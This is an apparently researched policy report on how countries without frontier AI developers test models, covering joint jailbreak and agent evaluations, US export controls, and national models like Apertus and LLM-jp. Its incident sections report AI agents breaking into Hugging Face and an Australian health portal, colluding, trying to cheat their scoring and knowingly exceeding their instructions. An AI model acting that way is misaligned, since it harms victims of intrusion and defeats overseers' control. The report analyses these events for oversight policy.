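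On a reading test that included unanswerable questions, the model scored 82.7 when the American institute tested it, 77.5 for Singapore's and 73.3 for Britain's. The Americans had let the model reason step by step and spent more time improving their instructions. The teams had varied their instructions on purpose to see how much difference it made, and the British institute, which got the lowest score, had already hired from DeepMind. The scores are therefore weak evidence that testers from a country with frontier developers are better at elicitation.

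The American institute also tested the model in fourteen languages and found that it did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. The members concluded that native speakers should help with such tests, and many more did in the second exercise, published in 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks, some of them from a set written by Japan's National Institute of Informatics. Another AI model judged the answers, and staff at the institutes checked its judgements in languages they knew.

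Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models responded acceptably to only about half the jailbreak attempts. In Kiswahili the two models differed by as much as 31 percentage points in one category, so a Kenyan ministry that chose between them based on their English results could easily pick the worse one.

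The AI judge and the human checkers disagreed about 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. Usually the model had given a warning followed by harmful help, and the AI judge had accepted the answer because of the warning. In one case, a user who had a lock of another man's hair asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what the test would need and advised consulting a lawyer. The AI judge accepted this answer, but the human checker rejected it.

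Some prompts made sense only under one country's law. Canada's institute checked the Cantonese answers with Hong Kong immigrants to Canada in mind. One prompt was meant to test whether the models would help someone infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. Someone who knew Canadian law could notice this without knowing how to train a model.

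The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents, and the United States did not take part. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore led tests in nine languages on fraud and leaks of private information. A large closed model behaved acceptably in 46% of tasks on average, and a smaller open-weight one in 23%. The agents were less dangerous than these figures suggest, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not use its tools.

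AI judges disagreed with people on between 15% and 41% of the tasks, depending on the judge and the language. The disagreement was generally greatest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In one case, the AI judges saw no harm in the actions of an agent that had been asked to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one. Some AI judges also passed agents that started on a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, which people counted as a failure.

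Several members changed the test to see whether the results would hold. France wrote simpler instructions for the AI judge and tried them on a model it ran itself. South Korea varied the randomness of the large model's answers, which made little difference. It also compared models of different sizes and found that larger models were mostly safer, but in one family the larger model did worse on fraud, and nobody could explain why.

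Britain led the hacking tests, and the only other members to run them were Australia and the EU's AI Office, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). They tested two open models on 40 harder and 79 easier tasks. One model used up its text allowance in about 81% of its failed attempts at the harder tasks. Doubling the allowance hardly helped, because the model was spending the text on approaches that led nowhere. But AISI later found that Mythos was still making progress at a limit 40 times as high, so testers have to check such settings again for each new model.

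Adan and colleagues found no later joint exercise published by October 2026. Britain now coordinates the network, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*, and in July the members published a guide to good practice. Some newer cooperation is between pairs of countries, such as the British and American tests of Kimi K3. Canada and South Korea agreed in July to exchange methods and tools, and The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* reports that Britain and Canada are exploring staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. If the experience of Collins's laser builders applies here, staff exchanges may matter more than the published guide.

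### Who ran the models

Adan and colleagues distinguish between contributing to a test and being able to run it. In every exercise, the institutes in charge also ran the models. Australia ran its own tests in both later exercises, while Kenya and Canada have no recorded runs in any exercise.

Having a domestic AI developer does not explain this, since Canada has Cohere and Australia has no comparable company. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, says the work drew on researchers from Data61, part of the national science agency. Australia did this work before opening its own AI safety centre, so a country can evidently start with the computer scientists it already employs. The reports don't show whether Canada was unable to run the models or agreed to do something else.

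Kenya wrote ten new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third exercise. Singapore ran them and supplied the instructions for marking them. Kenya's institute has permanent staff and a multi-year mandate, but no publicly documented computers of its own. So it could put Kenyan concerns into the exercise, but might not be able to repeat the tests when a new model came out.

Small studies do not always need much hardware. Adan and colleagues also examined twelve African evaluation projects. One, by Sunbird AI in Uganda, used only about 20 hours of GPU time to train and test speech-recognition models, and its researchers controlled both their methods and their resources. Other projects relied on free credits from technology companies. The team behind Uhura, a test in six African languages, used OpenAI credits to test OpenAI's models, and several team members worked for the company.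 The team still published its results, but OpenAI could have ended the work by withdrawing the credits.

India has supported model builders but does not yet have a working institute to test models. Asianet Newsable's *IndiaAI Mission appoints Saurabh Vijay as CEO, Sudeep as COO* (2026) reports that the government has selected twelve teams to develop Indian models and made more than 38,000 GPUs available to companies and universities. The government announced a safety institute in January 2025 and advertised for a director in May 2026. In October, Rudra Chaudhuri of the Global Innovation Square was still urging the government to get the institute running, writing in the Hindustan Times that no Indian body was dedicated to testing models released to Indian users.

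Other countries had meanwhile tested agents in Hindi and Telugu without an Indian institute, and those were two of the languages in which the AI judges were least reliable. India has many people who could have helped with those tests. The twelve teams may eventually supply testers too, but the government will have to hire them and assign them to testing.

### How much the comparison can show

The American case is good evidence that a country can have frontier developers without having a strong, independent institute. It is much weaker evidence of how useful those developers would be to an institute with enough money and the freedom to publish. China could provide a second case, but too little is known about its institute. No institute in the table is known to have both frontier developers in its own country and a budget like Britain's.

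The other countries differ in too many ways for a ranking to mean much. Britain started early, pays well and shares intelligence with the United States. An institute without early access to frontier models will publish fewer assessments of them, however skilled its staff are, so counting reports would mostly measure access.

The joint exercises reduce that problem, and they show that institutes in several countries without frontier developers can run standard tests, find errors in them and improve them. But the exercises did not include the harder parts of the job, such as finding a hidden fault or making an open-weight model as dangerous as a well-funded attacker could. The network could compare the institutes' skill more directly by giving them all the same models with planted faults.

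### Legal power as a route to access

A country can also require developers to give it access, even if none of them are based there. The EU has gone furthest. Schwab and colleagues surveyed the law in twenty jurisdictions up to the end of July 2026 and found that only the EU places a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, including by simulating attacks. Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate a model itself when the developer's documents are not enough, or to investigate a risk to the EU as a whole. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do this, and can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an online interface or other technical means. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million,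 whichever is higher. The 2024 text allowed the Commission to start enforcing these rules on 2 August 2026. On that timetable, the powers are four months old, too new to judge how well they work.

Britain has no powers like those of the EU's AI Office, but in April 2026 Britain's AISI was testing Anthropic's Mythos model and the AI Office was not. The EU could not yet enforce its rules. They might not have covered Mythos anyway, because they apply to models that companies put on the European market and Anthropic had not released Mythos to the public. Anthropic gave AISI the model voluntarily, presumably because it trusted the institute's staff and found their work useful.

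When a company gives access voluntarily, its engineers may also speak frankly about how to get the most out of the model, which AISI considers an important part of good testing. A law can make a company hand over a model, but it can't easily compel that frankness. Under a voluntary arrangement, though, the company can stop cooperating. Legal powers would protect an institute that published findings a developer disliked, but would not give it the skill to produce them. The right to appoint experts helps supply that skill, if enough of them do not depend on the developers for work.

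Some institutes do not want legal powers. The director of South Korea's institute compares it to a sherpa guiding the way and says it does not see itself as a regulator (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding*, 2026). The United States has also kept testing voluntary. In August it finalised a framework for measuring models' hacking abilities, which companies can choose to join (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026).

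A legal demand also works only if the developer wants to keep selling in the country that makes the demand. Few companies would give up the EU market, but Kenya on its own would have much less leverage. Leicht argues that even the EU's enforcement of its rules against frontier developers is politically fragile. Smaller countries could make their demands together. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI. The signatories would still have to turn that call into law, and Schwab and colleagues found that only 22% of the AI provisions they examined were in binding law.

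Small countries might benefit from the EU's powers without having any themselves. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that European rules will have limited influence abroad, because a company can sell the same model everywhere and prepare the extra paperwork only for Europe. This is partly an advantage for security testing. If the model is the same, any flaw the EU's AI Office finds is also present in the version sold in Kenya, and Kenya could act on it if the office shared the finding.

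No European or Kenyan law binds the American government. A legal right to test might have strengthened Britain's case when AISI lost its early access this autumn at the White House's request. But if Washington had issued an export ban instead of a request, a developer could not have obeyed both British and American law.

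## Cases from 2026: withdrawn access and AI agents that broke into computers

The American government restricted foreign access to American companies' AI models twice in 2026, with a legal order in June and a request in September. Between the two, AI agents that OpenAI was running for its own purposes broke into other organisations' computers, including the Australian government's. In each case, the country affected may have lacked skill, access to a model, or information about what a model had done. A domestic AI developer would have helped only if it could have supplied what was missing.

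### The June export order

On 12 June, Anthropic received an order restricting access to its two most advanced models: Fable 5, which was available to the public, and Mythos 5, a more specialised model for selected organisations. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the order as an "is-informed letter", a notice that applies export controls to a particular company. Anthropic now needed a licence to let any foreign person use the models, including its own foreign employees living in the United States. It could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everyone.

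Woodward and Rogoyski report that, according to lawyers, the United States had never before enforced export controls against the use of a running AI model. Earlier controls covered chips and copies of a model's weights, and foreigners using American software over the internet had generally not counted as receiving an export. Customers in allied countries got no warning and usually had no claim under their contracts.

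Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the danger. The company understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration in which the jailbroken model found a few minor, known software flaws, and said that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. According to the United States Studies Centre, an Australian research centre, the White House maintained that the models were too dangerous to release to non-US citizens.

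Anthropic had a commercial reason to call the jailbreak minor, and the government published no criteria that would let anyone check its decision. Britain's AISI was better placed than most to judge, because it had helped attack Fable's safeguards before the launch. Anthropic says that its staff, the American government, AISI and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total on these attacks, and that none of them found a universal jailbreak. But the order at first made no exception for allies, so Britain lost access to the models along with everyone else, despite its skill at testing them.

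A second letter, on 26 June, let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos. International users regained access to Fable on 1 July, after 19 days without it, with stricter safeguards in place.

Other countries lacked access during those days, and having their own developer would have replaced only part of what they lost. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. French companies could presumably still use Mistral AI's models, just as anyone could still run an open-weight model they had downloaded. But Mistral could not have helped a French institute find out whether the jailbreak was serious, because that required access to Fable. American companies also lost Fable, even though its developer was American.

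The United States Studies Centre suggests that independent experts examine alleged jailbreaks and recommend further safeguards, so that governments block models only on evidence that others can verify. It thinks Australia's AI Safety Institute and similar bodies could contribute. This would give testers in countries that don't build advanced AI some influence over these decisions, if the US government agreed to listen to them.

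### Australia's wait for Mythos Preview

Australia had already waited about two months for Mythos Preview, the earlier version that Anthropic gave only to organisations it trusted to use it for defence. The wait mattered because organisations that had the model could look for flaws in their own systems before attackers did.

Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that by early June Anthropic had given the model to 12 partners, mostly American technology companies and banks, and to more than 40 organisations that it did not name. The American government and AISI also had access, but most other governments had no access. The EU had recently announced that Anthropic had offered it access.

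How early a government got the model had little to do with whether it had AI developers. Britain published its tests in April, while the EU, where Mistral AI is based, still had only an offer more than a month later. Being a close American ally was not enough to get early access either, as Australia's case shows. If Britain got the model early because Anthropic valued AISI's work, then Britain's skill helped it get access. But the American government still took that access away two months later.

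It's hard to say how much the delay harmed Australia. Its AI Safety Institute was new and might not have been able to test Mythos Preview as thoroughly as AISI did. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports that the Department of Home Affairs told government agencies they "do not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models to stay protected" and should first fix basic weaknesses they had long neglected. This is sensible advice for an agency with old, unpatched software, but it doesn't help a government learn what attackers will soon be able to do. Chatham House warns that most decision-makers without access lack the information to prepare for a crisis.

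Neither research centre thinks such countries should respond by trying to build frontier models. The United States Studies Centre wants Australia to persuade Washington to give trusted allies priority. Chatham House prefers that countries bargain together, because AI companies want customers' trust and have their own reasons to avoid a major disruption. It adds that siding with one superpower does not guarantee access to the best models in an emergency.

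### The September hold on British testing

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until American agencies had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies".

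This makes some sense, because a model that can find unknown flaws gives a head start to whoever uses it first. But Britain had its own systems to secure, and letting AISI test a model is very different from releasing it. AISI had also tested Fable's safeguards before its launch, so either the policy was newer than the official suggested, or American agencies had seen Fable first and the British had hardly noticed the delay.

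Anthropic had already released a model called Mythos 5.1 to a group of American organisations without giving it to AISI. The company said it was working with the government to extend access to partners at home and abroad as quickly as possible.

In public, British officials played down the effect of the request, Business Standard reports. In a statement, the government called Britain "a world leader in AI security" and emphasised that AISI was still working closely with the American government and both companies. Meanwhile Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, lobbied for a reversal. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that he had succeeded. He confirmed this in a speech the next day and gave some of the credit to a recent summit of ministers and technology executives with King Charles III.

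Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days between the loss of access and its return, which is also the time between the two newspaper reports. The interruption was probably longer, because AISI already lacked access to Mythos 5.1 when Politico published its story. AISI did regain access, since by December it was reporting results from its tests of Mythos 5.2.

This case shows the difference between being able to assess a model and having access to it more clearly than any other in 2026. AISI presumably had much the same staff, software and experience throughout, but it could not assess Mythos 5.1 until someone in Washington allowed it to. A British developer would have given AISI another model to test, but testing that model would have revealed little about Mythos 5.1.

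Owning a developer might still have helped Britain bargain. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that Narayan planned to argue for more British technology, so that the country would have a greater say in how AI shapes the future. Supporters of a multinational developer hope for similar influence. But Britain regained access within weeks without a frontier developer, apparently through lobbying. AISI's usefulness to the Americans may have helped, since the two governments had tested Kimi K3 together in July. A country with no such institute and fewer friends in Washington could not count on the same result.

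When a journalist asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan replied, "When you're reliant on someone else's technology, you have to be clear-eyed", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. He was still very confident that AISI would be able to test the latest generation of models.

### Investigating the attack on Hugging Face

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and data. OpenAI invited three outsiders to examine what the agents had done: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group. Neither organisation builds frontier models.

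Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how their test was scored so that they could cheat. Many had been struggling with tasks that could not be completed in the permitted way. Their written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their instructions, but joined in because they thought it would help the other agents.

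The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment. They had planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice because the first sets of data were incomplete. OpenAI chose the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. It later supplied 1,196 more, some of them duplicates, from a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board. The investigators also had about 1.2 million entries from that board, and they talked in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers.

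To check whether OpenAI had given them everything, the outside investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This check of a developer's records required no experience of training models.

But there was far too much material for three people to read, so they had AI agents do most of the analysis. OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth of computing services for this free of charge. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice, and they often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. The investigators could not rule out that their own agents had lied to them. An institute that depends on foreign models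 for its audits would have the same worry, although it could at least compare results from several companies' models.

OpenAI also set the terms of the investigation. It could remove any information that was not already public, and it removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model in the attack. The investigators could not run that model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either. The investigators had agreed not to examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how much damage the agents had done or whether the company's planned fixes would be effective. OpenAI also commented on the draft report, and the investigators changed some of the emphasis and tone in response.

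Wijk and colleagues clearly had the skill to reconstruct a complicated attack, but they lacked permission to investigate the rest. One of the forbidden questions, how training had produced the behaviour, might also have required skill that only builders have. An OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain situations, which could explain why they obeyed one another so readily, but the investigators had agreed not to pursue this. METR wants future investigators to find out whether particular rounds of reinforcement learning caused such behaviour, and acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. People who have run reinforcement learning at a frontier developer would probably be better at this, but nobody has yet let outsiders try.

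### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

The agency Services Australia runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and publishes Medicare statistics through an online portal. On 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into this portal and retrieved non-public information. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

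Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes how slowly the news travelled. It is based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister gave to parliament in November.

| What happened | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had not yet recorded the breach | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI knew but had not told Australia | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
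| Services Australia had OpenAI's email, but the prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute did not know | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. It emailed its warning to an address Services Australia provides for security tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The agency's staff took until 15 September to confirm the flaw. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in California that month, about a week before the company sent the warning.

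The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised OpenAI for the delay. He also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

Australia mainly lacked information, and an Australian AI developer could not have provided it, because only OpenAI had the records of what its agent had done. Australia also lacked ordinary skills. People who knew the portal well and watched it closely might have noticed the intrusion in June. Once OpenAI had described the flaw, Services Australia's staff confirmed it with help from security testers, and they didn't need anyone who had trained a model. Most of the last nine days were lost because the email went to a public inbox and moved slowly through the government.

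A review by several Australian government bodies, including the AI Safety Institute, produced 18 recommendations, and Albanese accepted them all on 10 November. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that the government published the recommendations but not the review's findings, so outsiders can't check how well the recommendations match what went wrong. Albanese announced that companies would have to report incidents, although the recommendation on reporting only asks the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting".

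He also promised a regulator that could penalise companies and evaluate models independently, with legislation to follow next year, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The regulator will need technical staff. Experts had already called for more money and people for the AI Safety Institute after the breach, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*.

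### Whether any organisation can contain AI agents

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that any organisation can practise containment, and they base this partly on the Hugging Face attack. They think OpenAI's models did what OpenAI had told them to do and the people in charge failed to enforce any limits, so they object to the common description of the models as having gone rogue. They conclude that much of the near-term danger comes from how people deploy AI.

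They wrote before METR's investigation came out, and its findings complicate their argument. OpenAI's instructions did set limits, and the agents knowingly exceeded them. Someone who expects an agent to follow its instructions will protect a network less carefully than someone who knows that it may not. Good containment therefore depends partly on evaluation, because an organisation has to know how an agent tends to behave before deciding how much freedom to give it. A hospital could learn this from its national institute or from published tests, which it could understand without building a model.

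Australia has written guidance of this kind without having a frontier AI developer. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, advises organisations to start agents on clearly defined, low-risk work, restrict their permissions, and give them more freedom only gradually. It published this advice on 24 July, less than two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

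Building advanced AI has not made companies reliably good at containment. OpenAI failed in June and again in July, and on 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computers. AISI also failed in July. All three organisations were doing something harder than most will attempt. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents at once on hacking tasks, with some safeguards switched off, while a tax office might run a few agents with the usual safeguards on. These failures do not show that a tax office would fail too.

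The Medicare breach shows a more serious gap in the argument. Services Australia was not running the agent that broke in, so it could not have contained the agent. It could only have defended its portal, as it would against a human hacker. Woodward and Rogoyski think such defences still work, because the AI attacks seen so far have relied on familiar weaknesses such as unpatched software and default passwords.

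Defenders have less time than they used to, however. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said attackers once took about two and a half years to exploit a flaw after its detection and now take about ten hours. If he is right, Services Australia took more than three times as long to notice OpenAI's email as attackers now take to exploit a flaw. Frontier models can help defenders keep up. Narayan reported that two British government pilots had used them to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, although these may include many false alarms. An agency can start with the basics and still benefit from access to better models later.

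### Whether developers see incidents first

A supporter of the claim about builders could reply that a country cannot protect itself against incidents it never hears about, and that developers hear about them first. For example, OpenAI, not Australia, discovered the Medicare breach, and Australia might never have known about it if the company had kept quiet.

However, iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports, citing people familiar with the investigation, that OpenAI noticed its agents' attack on Hugging Face only well after someone had contained it and alerted the FBI. A well-defended victim can therefore notice a break-in before the developer does, though a small hospital would probably be slower than a technology company like Hugging Face.

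Investigators also need to explain a break-in once it has been noticed. The victim's records may show that someone got in and what they took, but the developer's records show which agent did it, what instructions it had and how it reasoned. Wijk and colleagues could explain the agents' motives because OpenAI gave them those records. A national developer would have similar records only for its own agents, so an Australian company's files would have contained nothing about OpenAI's agent. Owning a developer would therefore give a country early warning only of incidents that its own company caused.

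Even that advantage depends on the law. After the attack on Hugging Face, two members of the US Congress asked OpenAI whether it knew of other similar cases, and the company refused to answer, according to Fortune (2026). No American law required it to disclose them. No company trains frontier models in the EU, but Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the worst ones within two. In September the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about a German wiki that the company's agents had hijacked, but would not say when the report arrived.

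A rule like the EU's would have helped Australia somewhat. If the 15 days had started when OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach, Services Australia would have heard about it by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. The rule would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. A government would also need a way to make companies look harder for breaches, such as independent audits, which an Australian parliamentary committee has recommended.

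The committee also proposed requiring companies that train frontier models in Australia to give the Australian Signals Directorate early access to them, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*. Australia could then benefit from frontier training in the country without owning the developer. The proposal would not cover models trained elsewhere, and companies could avoid the requirement by building their data centres in another country.

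The companies might not resist a duty to report. In October OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome one, and acknowledged that reporting to the government was currently voluntary. The American position was also changing. On 9 October President Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026).

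Reporting duties work only when a developer can see what its models are doing. If someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own computers to attack a hospital, the developer has no record of the attack. The hospital and whichever government agency helps it will have to work out what happened from the traces the attack left.

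## What countries gain by training their own models, and what it costs

Several governments in countries without a frontier developer fund smaller models of their own. If training a model teaches people to assess AI, we would expect these programmes to have produced security findings, test methods or people who later became testers. Switzerland and Japan are good places to look because their teams publish their training data and methods along with the models.

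### Switzerland's Apertus

The universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the supercomputing centre CSCS released the Apertus language models in September 2025, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) say in *Apertus* that they wanted to respect the wishes of people whose text is used for training and to serve languages that other models neglect. They left out websites whose owners had opted out, and trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. They also wanted outsiders to be able to audit the models, and the project's leaders hoped the work would strengthen Swiss AI expertise. But the team did not list learning to audit other developers' models as an aim.

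Its most useful security finding is about memorisation. A model that has memorised part of its training data may repeat private text to a stranger. To prevent this, the team used a technique that skips some tokens in each passage when adjusting the weights, so the model never learns the whole passage. They tested it by adding extracts from Project Gutenberg books to the training data a set number of times and later asking the model to continue them. The technique prevented word-for-word recall even after 128 repetitions. It failed for some texts that also appeared on websites with slightly different spacing, because it skipped different tokens in each copy, so the model could learn the whole text by combining them.

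Outsiders could not have run this experiment, because it required control of the training data. An assessor could use the result when asking whether a model trained on hospital records might leak them. The team also planted documents for research on data poisoning, but no results from that work seem to have appeared yet.

The team's other safety tests needed no experience of training models. The larger Apertus model went along with 31.9% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a public test, compared with 38.8% for a Llama model of the same size and 10.6% for a similar Qwen model. The team also asked a jailbroken version questions about weapons and judged its answers no more useful than other sources people could find quickly. They did not try to make Apertus resist jailbreaks, because anyone can train the safeguards out of an open-weight model.

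They did find that a testing tool, OpenAI's software for flagging harmful text, missed a threat in Portuguese but gave its English translation a high score for violence. A Portuguese speaker could have noticed this without having trained a model.

Much of what the engineers learned was about keeping up to 4,096 chips working together. Faulty driver software slowed some processors unpredictably, a bug in the operating system crashed machines, and other programs took memory that the training run needed. Like the know-how of Collins's laser builders, this knowledge would help someone build the next model, but it would be of little use in finding out whether an AI agent can break into a hospital's network.

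It is hard to find anyone who became a tester by working on Apertus. Its contributor list includes Javier Rando, who trained the models for the poisoning study described earlier, but doesn't show whether he learned his skills on the project, and he also works for Anthropic. Switzerland is not a member of the international network of testing institutes.

Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports that Apertus has had more than four million downloads and has at least 70 known uses. The canton of Ticino, for example, uses it to translate official documents. An engineer at a Swiss company that works with the model estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at release. The team released version 1.5 in July and plans version 2.0 for 2027. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, told CSCS (2026) that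 Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

### Japan's LLM-jp

Japanese researchers started LLM-jp, a project run by Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII), in May 2023. *LLM-jp* (2024) explains that a few large organisations controlled most of the money and computing power needed to develop language models, and the researchers wanted to develop Japanese ones themselves.

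Japan's official purpose is closer to oversight than Switzerland's. The science ministry pays for LLM-jp through a programme to make generative AI transparent and reliable. NII's director, Sadao Kurohashi, told a ministry committee that the project publishes its data and methods so that researchers can work out how language models function, and that it also aims to train AI researchers (黒橋, 2026, *「生成AIモデルの透明性・信頼性の確保に向けた研究開発拠点形成事業」令和7年度実績報告*). The project has 149 staff, including 60 student research assistants.

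In April 2026 NII released two models, with about 8.6 billion and 32 billion parameters. NII's *Release of New Japanese LLMs, "LLM-jp-4 8B" and "LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B"* reports that both beat GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on a test of Japanese conversation. The answers were marked by GPT-5.4, an American model, so even this national programme relied on a foreign developer to judge its work. LLM-jp's *リリース*, a list of its releases, now includes newer models with 33 billion parameters. In July the team began training a model with about 300 billion parameters, which it expects to finish by March 2027.

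The project has produced a test method. Satoshi Sekine (関根) leads its safety group. *「生成AIの安全性ベンチマークをAll Japan/One Teamで構築するプロジェクト」ご紹介とお誘い* (関根, 2025) describes how an early version of the model, when asked for especially cruel ways to kill someone, listed several. After the team trained it on 244 examples of safe answers, it refused. By September 2024 the team had written 1,800 questions and answers by hand and published them as AnswerCarefully. They cover subjects that foreign test sets might miss, such as discrimination based on where in Japan someone comes from, and telephone fraud in which the caller pretends to be a relative. The team has since added questions that sound dangerous but are fine to answer, and others about territorial disputes.

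The international network used prompts from NII in its second joint exercise, so the institute's work has helped testers in other countries. But writing good questions about Japanese fraud mainly takes knowledge of Japan. LLM-jp gave the team a reason to write the questions and a model to try them on, and a foreign open-weight model could have done both.

Other LLM-jp research did depend on having trained the models. Researchers used copies saved at 16 points during training to study how models learn both Japanese and English. They found that the models first learn the languages separately and later connect them. This finding might eventually help explain why safeguards are often weaker outside English, although the researchers were not studying safeguards.

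Sekine is the programme's clearest link to professional testing, because his slides list him under both NII's model-building centre and Japan's AI Safety Institute. However, he had worked on natural language processing since 1987 and joined NII's centre only in 2024, so little of his skill can have come from LLM-jp. More than half of the participating students go on to work in corporate research departments. The main employers Kurohashi lists include NTT, SoftBank and Sony, but no AI testing body.

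NII wants to establish a leading research centre for AI safety and security by March 2029. Its researchers would study vulnerabilities, misuse and resistance to attack alongside model building. Finding flaws in foreign models that testers elsewhere have missed would be better evidence that building models helps a country judge AI security than anything LLM-jp has produced so far.

### What the training costs

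The table estimates the computing cost of these models using the rule applied earlier to small experiments. It covers only each model's main training run, at rental prices of $3 to $4.50 per GPU-hour.

| | Apertus 70B | LLM-jp-4 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | About 32 billion |
| Training tokens | 15 trillion | 11.7 trillion |
| Operations | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Times below the 10²⁶ threshold | About 15 | About 40 |
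| GPU-hours | About 6 million | About 1.6 million |
| Rental cost | $18 million to $27 million | $5 million to $7 million |

The Swiss team estimated its own operations and GPU-hours. The Japanese figures assume the same speed per chip as in the earlier calculations.

The full programmes cost much more, because they also pay for salaries, experiments and failed runs. LLM-jp could use 1,528 H200 chips from mid-April 2025 to the end of March 2026. Running continuously, the chips would provide about 12.8 million GPU-hours. That would cost $69 million at Nebius's October rate of $5.40 per GPU-hour, though a government that owns its computers would pay a different price. EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative* says the initiative behind Apertus started with more than 10 million GPU-hours and has 20 million Swiss francs from the ETH Domain, the group of federal institutions to which both universities belong.

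A country can study the resulting models without spending any of this. Anyone can download Apertus, its training code and the copies of the model saved during training. AI Singapore, a national programme, adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages partly because it wanted to know exactly what data had gone into the model. An institute in Kenya could likewise use Apertus to study memorisation. It would miss only the experience of training the model, which has so far contributed little to security testing in Switzerland or Japan.

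### Other national programmes

Results from Switzerland and Japan may not hold elsewhere. The Netherlands is building a Dutch model called GPT-NL, and South Korea and India also support national models. For example, a programme that made its engineers spend time at a testing institute could produce many more testers than Apertus or LLM-jp.

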